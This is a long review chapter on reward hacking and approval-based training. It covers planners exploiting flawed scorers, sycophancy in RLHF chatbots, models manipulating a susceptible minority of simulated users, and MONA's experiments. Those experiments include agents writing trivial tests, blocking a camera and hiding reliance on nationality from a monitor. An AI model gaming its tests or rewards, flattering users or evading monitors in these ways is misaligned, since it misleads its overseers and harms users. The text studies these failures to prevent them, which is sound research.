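Calibration sets the strength of the search by testing the scorer on the planner's own proposals. An evaluator ranks 100 pairs of proposals, and the planner works out the share c that the scorer orders the same way. It then estimates the correlation between score and true value as

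sin(π × (c − ½))

A share of 50% gives a correlation of zero, so the planner doesn't search. A share of 75% gives 0.71 and allows a moderate search. Bakshi and Bose call this rule the safest fix they tested, and it succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate. However, the cloned policy did better without a planner in four of the five columns. The rule prevents most of the damage from searching with a bad scorer, but it rarely makes the search worthwhile. On the window task, where search helps, the rule was too cautious.

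That comparison used the true reward, available only in a simulator, as the evaluator. When the author whose labels had trained the scorer did the ranking instead, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Correcting the first author's result for its many ties also raised success to 10 of 10. This bears on the case where the overseer is mistaken, since an evaluator who shares the labeller's errors can't detect them.

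The most effective fix was to label clips from the planner's own runs. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 comparisons, let the planner run with it, and used the other 250 comparisons on clips from those runs. Hard search then scored 834, up from 504 with the same number of labels. Adding a cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, which beat the cloned policy and matched the result from 2,000 ordinary labels. The same repair dealt with plan B in the workshop, and it seems to work here for the same reason. Bakshi and Bose tried it only on the drawer and only with synthetic labels. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for world models. A language model predicts the results of research experiments, and its developers add the real outcomes of a few top-rated proposals to its records.

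All the tasks were simulated and the scorers were small. The human labels for the arm covered two tasks and came from two people, both authors. Most averages come from 10 runs. The robots had no way to influence the people who labelled the clips, so the study provides no evidence about plans like D, which win approval by changing what the overseer sees.

### Planners that exploit world models

The problem Ha and Schmidhuber encountered in 2018 persists in much newer systems. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on three published world models. The planner scores each plan by how closely its predicted result matches a picture of the goal. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new ones around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

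In these experiments, the current plan was executed after every round, which shows when a search has found a good plan and then abandoned it. On a task that involves going through a door in a wall, the share of problems solved peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted result kept getting closer to the goal. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost 8% or less.

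The world model's predicted score separated plans that worked from plans that failed about as well as chance, and the best of several measures of unfamiliarity did only slightly better. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the wall task to a mistake in the training data, where the agent moved two units per action in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both distances and still had a normal test error. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

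They also found a remedy that doesn't require correcting the data. A small network infers from the predicted states which actions would have produced them, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match. This raised success on the wall task to 76%, compared with 61% for a penalty based on an ensemble. It didn't help planners that rarely lost good plans, and it cut the success of one from 67% to 52%. The remedy relies on the world model predicting a whole sequence of states, but an approval model usually returns a single number, which leaves much less to check.

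Frequent replanning also protects a planner. On the wall task, a planner without the penalty solved 88% of the problems when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and then planned a second time.

The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that plans with a language model as its world model, outperformed agents that react without planning. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models predict a computer's next state well, but their performance drops quickly when they have to plan a whole procedure.

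*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) shows the optimizer's curse in such an agent. The agent plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give their orders at the same time. It samples up to 10 sets of orders, has a language model predict the board after each, and picks the set that is predicted to gain the most territory. When the researchers told the model what the other players would do, the agent gained more territory by sampling more candidates, and it did almost as well as if it had used the game's real rules. Without that information, as in a normal game, the predicted gain kept growing with the number of candidates while the real gain hardly changed.

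The wall and Diplomacy experiments both score plans against a fixed goal, so neither tests any of the three approval gaps. But they show that a perfect approval model wouldn't be enough, because the planner can also be wrong about what a plan will do. If the planner in the workshop wrongly predicted that plan B would leave the room clean, an overseer who judged the predicted result would approve the plan.

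### Verifiers that choose a language model's answers

A language model that solves a mathematical problem step by step can use a *verifier*, a learned model that scores partial solutions, to decide which ones to continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this guided search with writing many independent solutions. With one solution per problem, the verifier could raise the share of problems solved by more than 20 percentage points. With 32 solutions, guided search solved a smaller share than independent attempts did, by as much as 46 points on one group of problems. In most failures, the model had written a promising partial solution, but the verifier's scores led the search to discard it.

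The comparison is somewhat unfair to the verifier because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, and someone would still have to pick out the right one. The verifiers also learned to predict correctness instead of a person's approval, so the study has no overseer, but it tests an error much like the approval model's mispredictions.

Best-of-n selection doesn't have that problem, because it commits to one answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers per question and used a reward model to choose one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among all 512. Accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of varied reasoning problems unlike those used to tune the method.

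Their remedy penalises unusual answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and the size of its error measures how unusual a new answer is. With this penalty, accuracy on the school problems was still 81.1% when there were 512 answers to choose from, but choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score gave 80.3%. On the varied problems, typicality alone gave 22.1%, against 11.0% for the reward score with the penalty. Much of the improvement therefore came from relying less on the reward model.

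The drop in accuracy shows that the reward model scored wrong answers above correct ones, but nobody asked people to rate the answers it chose. The model may have mispredicted what people would prefer in some cases and correctly predicted that human raters would prefer the wrong answer in others.

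## Sycophancy in models trained on human ratings

Human raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer, and training on their ratings can make a chatbot more likely to give one. The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful. A chatbot trained by RLHF usually writes one answer without scoring alternatives, so its behavior shows how training on ratings affects a system with no explicit planner.

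### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

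To find out whether human ratings could be responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer people chose. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

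An effect this small can still change behaviour a lot. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. With a distance penalty of β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A model that agreed 10% of the time before training would then agree 55% of the time.

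Truthfulness can cancel this out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by a model's answers to prompts in which the user signals a false belief, so an agreeing answer is also untruthful. If truthful answers also have a lead of 0.24 points, training does not change the odds of an agreeing answer.

This may help to explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the preference model for Claude 2. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant repeat a user's mistake less often, while reinforcement learning made it do so more often. The two experiments started from different models, and the one used for reinforcement learning was sycophantic before that training began.

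*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* compared persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with truthful answers. The preference model rated the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's question, so flattery doesn't explain their mistakes. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because a preference model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably do worse.

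In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three collections of human comparisons. Agreement isn't always a fault, so they separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

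| Collection | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters still strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. Raters' approval of misplaced agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and how researchers ask the question.

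### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because its errors are hard to spot. Wen and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one fitted to ratings of similar answers and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

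They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results on 250 questions per task. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each question or 10 minutes for each program and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and training score | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
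| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't account for the increase. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests on them, so they were not putting in less effort.

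Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models got more questions right, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed training score caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the evaluators worked under time pressure, and the study doesn't show how well people with more time or expertise would have done.

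### Training on users' own ratings

A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training can only reinforce what works on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what could happen if developers trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users in therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, requests for advice and political discussions. In each setting, some or all of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful or dishonest answers.

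The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it was giving harmful or dishonest answers in every setting. Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and gave them harmful answers, while still treating the rest appropriately. This also happened when the descriptions of susceptible users didn't call them gullible.

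Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and with 2% of users susceptible the scores were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, this replaced an obvious kind of dishonesty with a subtler one, much as each repair in the workshop example led the planner to another bad plan.

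The experiment shows that a small minority of users who reward such answers can be enough for a model to learn to give them, and that an average over all users can hide this. Because the users were simulated, it can't show how many real people would reward such answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the product's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

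The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, the use of fresher data and the way training used feedback. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because so much changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

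Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

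The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. They measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so flattery that pleased users would have counted as an improvement. The testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on whether users approved.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier in the same week as the longer account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

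### Newer models and their users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though not the latest models from those companies. They sent each model 3,298 messages written to elicit misplaced agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

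Many assistants now store information about their users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's test results, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, though excessively discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. The model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects of this on behaviour so far, but it is a reason to treat low sycophancy scores with some caution.

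Small open models are still sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The finished models sided with the user's stated opinion more than 91% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a user argued against a correct answer, the models gave it up in 43% to 68% of cases.

Even a low rate of changed answers can be misleading, because a model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preference by more than its original answer's lead over the alternative. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that training a model as an assistant makes these leads two to twenty times larger, usually with little gain in accuracy. The finished model may therefore change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.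 The larger leads also make its wrong answers harder to correct.

Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models misled novices solving problems, made people's attitudes more extreme and increased overconfidence. They also cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI reduced people's prosocial intentions and promoted dependence. People can therefore be worse off after conversations they rate highly, and a rating given at the end of the conversation won't reveal this harm.

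### Showing raters the outcome first

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose delaying the rating until the rater has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates the outcomes.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises shoppers who can't see the products' features. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot that claims one of them does will get a good rating if the shopper rates the conversation immediately. Under RLHS, the simulated shopper buys the television, learns that it isn't 8K, and then rates the chatbot, so the false claim lowers the rating.

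Liang and colleagues measured the true value of each decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the shopper's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. When they trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell below zero, but both rose when they trained on hindsight ratings.

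They then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one was much worse for its users. The study's participants were real people, but a language model supplied the ratings used in training. The gains only partly carried over to a general benchmark, where RLHS lowered the sycophancy score from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

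Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. As long as the simulator never sees what the chatbot said, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulator's predictions, so it has no incentive to create false expectations. But an inaccurate simulator can still train the chatbot to give bad advice. If the simulator overrates a brand of television, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand.

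RLHS and the repair for plan D in the workshop both try to base the rating on evidence that the agent can't influence, although RLHS has the overseer rate simulated outcomes and the repair moved the rating to before the plan was carried out. RLHS would stop plan D if the simulation showed the overseer the dust itself, but not if it showed the readings from the moved sensor. Rating outcomes can also bring back reward hacking that takes several steps, because it rewards every step that led to the outcome.

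### Three explanations

Suppose a chatbot trained on ratings tells a user that a false belief is true. There are at least three ways this could have come about:

- **A reinforced habit.** Raters approved of similar answers, so training made them more likely. The chatbot doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction.
- **An error in the reward model.** Raters would have rejected such answers, but the reward model scored them highly.
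- **An internal model of the rater.** The chatbot has learned to predict what the person judging it will approve of, and this prediction guides its answer.

These can occur together. A chatbot could have acquired an internal model of the rater because raters made mistakes or because the reward model was inaccurate.

Human ratings may also not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each stage of training. Models that had learned only from ordinary text and example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a later stage that rewards checkable answers.

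Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. Models trained only to predict text already lean towards an answer that the prompt claims is right, and they lean further when the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly keep their answer when a user simply objects to it. Models trained as assistants give up correct answers more often when a user objects, and this begins with training on example answers. Preference training then reduced the tendency in one family of models and increased it in another.

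This is strong evidence that a sycophantic answer doesn't have to come from ratings of the model's own answers. Ratings could still have contributed indirectly, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Both studies traced mainly small models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues best separates rater mistakes from reward-model errors. Human evaluators approved more of the wrong answers, which they would have rejected if only the reward model had been in error. The Chatbot Arena votes also point to rater mistakes, since people cast them directly. The preference model's 95% preference for endorsements over bare corrections is less informative, because nobody asked the crowd workers to make that comparison.

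Automatic graders can add errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement, which the request hadn't mentioned. Training a small model with graders that emphasised these values led to 39.9% inappropriate agreement, compared with 36.9% when the graders favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. With randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

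It is much harder to tell a habit from an internal model of the rater. Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote for themselves, which the model had never seen. The model may have learned to predict the evaluators, but a habit of getting the easy cases right would also explain the result, because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests and training had rewarded programs that passed simple tests. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these programs, although it had identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. The model that wrote these programs may have had no internal sign of deceit, or the detector may have measured the wrong one.

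Yao and colleagues found that when a user names another answer, most assistants abandon answers they were sure of almost as readily as ones they weren't. This suggests that they aren't weighing the objection as evidence, but it doesn't show whether they concede out of fixed habit or because they predict that the user will approve.

The model that treated 2% of users differently comes closer to fitting the third explanation, because its answers depended on who would be rating them. Still, it could have learned to give certain answers in response to certain cues. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning their models wrote before answering and found that the models sometimes seemed willing to manipulate people, nearly always justifying it as being for the user's own good. They drew no firm conclusion about intent, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

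In the profile experiment, a profile of the user increased agreement and a profile of someone else didn't, so the models must have used the profile's contents. But they may have used them to work out the user's opinions without predicting approval.

A more decisive experiment would let a model infer, from facts it never saw in training, that a particular rater gives high marks to people who contradict him. A model guided by a prediction of approval would start to disagree with him, while one that agrees out of habit would keep agreeing. The facts would have to be indirect, because a model might treat a plain statement of the rater's taste as an instruction. Audits for hidden aims use other methods to try to tell these two kinds of model apart.

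### What carries over to planners

The results about raters also apply directly to planners. People approve of some wrong answers even when they are trying to find the truth and are paid for finding it, so plans like C are a realistic danger. Predicting the overseer more accurately can't prevent such plans, and may make the problem worse if the planner can tell overseers apart. The chatbot that singled out 2% of users needed only a crude way of recognising them.

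Chatbots can be sycophantic without searching for answers that fool people. Most of the evidence fits habits that training reinforced or that models picked up from text and examples. Sycophancy rates in chatbots are therefore a poor guide to how often a planner, which does search, would find such answers.

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues instructed a chatbot to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used Claude 2's preference model to choose among them. This search reduced sycophancy overall, so selecting for approval can favour the truth. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truthfulness chose. So for about half of these misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

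## Training one step at a time with far-sighted approval

A chatbot can win approval with a single sycophantic answer. An agent that acts over many steps can also do something now to raise a later rating, as in plan D, where moving the dust sensor leads to a better inspection result. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives credit for a reward to the earlier actions that led to it, including any that corrupted the evidence.

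*Myopic training* withholds that credit and reinforces each action only by its own immediate rating. Alone, it would give the agent no reason to take actions whose benefits come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines it with an overseer who rates each step by how useful they expect it to be, without waiting to see what it leads to. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The researchers, then at Google DeepMind, built on Christiano's approval-directed agents and turned the idea into a training method they could test.

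### The two objectives

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the average of

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + … up to the last step

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA looks for the action that maximises

r(i) + a(i)

where a(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Setting γ to 0 in the ordinary objective leaves only r(i), so MONA is fully short-sighted training with the overseer's foresight added.

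Both methods can produce an agent that works towards distant results. In ordinary training, the foresight comes from what happened after each action, so the agent can learn strategies that nobody understands. In MONA, it comes from the overseer's predictions, so training favours a strategy only if the overseer can see why each step would help. The change to the training program is small. Developers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual algorithm on those steps.

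Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack *multi-step* if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. MONA targets only these hacks. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that this choice assumes a single action is easier to evaluate than a long sequence, because it gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. It also assumes that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, because developers can choose steps small enough to have little effect on the world.

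### What the agent has an incentive to control

The main theoretical result uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. Earlier work by Everitt, Carey and colleagues showed that this is true exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to something the agent is maximising. Farquhar and colleagues apply this to the action at step i:

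| Training | Incentive to control | No incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The current state and reward, and every later state and reward | None of these |
| MONA | The current state, and the reward and approval for this step | Every later state and reward |

The proof follows the causal arrows from an action to the current state, then to the next state, and so on to the last reward. In ordinary training, all the rewards along the way count towards the action, so the agent has a reason to influence everything that leads to them. MONA doesn't count the later rewards towards the action, so no path through a later state leads to anything the agent is maximising.

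The agent still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current step by making the overseer believe that the action will turn out well, whether or not it will. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but they acknowledge that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

The theorem also holds only if the diagram is right. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving the rating, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to the approval, and the incentive to control those states returns. The theorem is also about what training rewards, which may differ from the goals the trained agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues do not guarantee that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step hacks, because the first step of a hack might happen to look good to the overseer, and the agent could then exploit the situation it had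 created by accident. They think this is much less dangerous than a training process that actively searches for such hacks.

### MONA in the workshop

Suppose the developers train an agent in the workshop instead of having it search over whole plans. Moving the sensor takes several steps, starting with unscrewing it. The overseer then inspects the workshop and gives it a 9, instead of the 7 it would have given if the agent had replaced the filter. If the inspection is the only reward, ordinary training credits the unscrewing with the 9, and the agent learns to unscrew the sensor.

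With MONA, the overseer rates the unscrewing when the agent proposes it. Even if they suspect nothing, they only have to think it less useful than replacing the filter and give it, say, a 4 instead of a 7 for the agent to learn to replace the filter. The high rating at the inspection doesn't add to the reward for the unscrewing, so the agent gains nothing by preparing for the inspection. Plan D could still happen if each of its steps looked like the most useful thing to do at the time.

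This protection disappears if the agent can move the sensor in a single action and the overseer looks at the new readings before rating that action, because Plan D is then a single-step hack.

MONA doesn't prevent plan C, because sending the incomplete report is a single action that the overseer would approve of. It doesn't prevent plan B either, because myopic training is as likely as ordinary training to reinforce an action that the approval model overrates. Both plans still score higher than replacing the filter.

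### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks. In the main comparisons, both agents got the same feedback, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. An untrained copy of the same model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The task represents situations where people rely on an agent to help measure its own success.

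The researchers compared the methods in ten runs of each. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, for example, every test used a list that was already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. This model got a high reward but did badly on the researchers' better, held-out tests. The MONA model got a lower reward, but it wrote more varied tests and did better on the held-out ones. Both models tried hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

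Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

This task also has a single-step hack, in which the model writes a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues report that the model sometimes did this. MONA doesn't remove the incentive for this hack, because it takes place entirely in the coding step. The length penalty removed that incentive, because such programs are long.

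### Deciding on loans

In the second task, the same model handled invented loan applications. It first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. It then read only the summary and accepted or rejected the application. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

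The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. These results come from five runs of each method.

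In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the model still didn't mention nationality openly. This suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before their training began, and that this affected which strategies it tried. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will be open about its reasons just because they never penalised it for giving them.

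Early in training, a copy of the model that hadn't been trained on the task could use the summaries nearly as well as the trained model could. The hack became multi-step only later, when the trained model's two steps came to depend on each other. MONA prevented both the early and later versions because it never credited the summary with the reward for the decision.

### Blocking a camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a puzzle on a four-by-four grid. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The approval came from a program that had computed the intended solution in advance.

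Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The percentages show how often the trained agents behaved in each way, not how many training runs ended in hacking.

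Farquhar and colleagues also used this puzzle to test different training horizons. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent optimises its own rewards, and it relies on approval for everything after that. Longer horizons made hacking more likely, but they also helped the agent do the task when the approval was noisy. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval did. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, they could use a longer horizon before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the simplest hack takes, so they would have to make a cautious guess at a safe horizon.

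In another test, the agent began with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This shows that MONA does not work only by making the agent less likely to discover the hack.

The three tasks are good evidence that the method does what the theorem predicts, but weaker evidence about how much it would help elsewhere, because the researchers designed them to make hacking easy to produce and observe. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

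### Ratings that depend on outcomes

An overseer could predict more accurately by finding out what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a fixed model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision was used as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, and the agent couldn't coordinate with its own second step because the fixed model took that step. The hack came back anyway, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality without being aware of it. Changing the nationality on an application affected the decisions again.

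Farquhar and colleagues list ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on a rating | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Excludes steps whose benefit the overseer can't see |
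| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulation | The agent may steer them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Incentives are nearly those of ordinary training |
| Waits for the real result | Identical to ordinary training |

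They expect the second method often to be the right one, and their main experiments used it.

One proof in the MONA paper, intended to show that MONA can produce capable agents, also shows why the source of the approval matters. If the approval for each action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would get after it, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. But when the reward is flawed, the policy that earns the most may be a hack. In Camera Dropbox, approval calculated this way from the flawed reward would have taught the MONA agent to block the camera. The agent avoided this because its approval came from a program written to favor the right outcome.

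RLHS made a shopping chatbot more honest by having raters see simulated outcomes first, which conflicts with the warning against outcome-based ratings. But rating after seeing outcomes and rating in advance address different faults. A shopper who has heard a false claim about a television needs to see the outcome to find out that the claim is false. In plan D the agent has corrupted the outcome, so an overseer who sees the clean readings before rating the unscrewing may rate it more highly. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that, for future superhuman systems, it is safer to rate actions in advance and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer AI help. That help would have to be good enough to catch the false claim about the television.

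Liang and colleagues' argument for RLHS depends on the simulator having no access to what the chatbot said. The loan task couldn't meet this condition, because whoever makes the decision has to read the summary. Showing raters the outcome therefore seems most defensible when the agent can't affect how the outcome looks.

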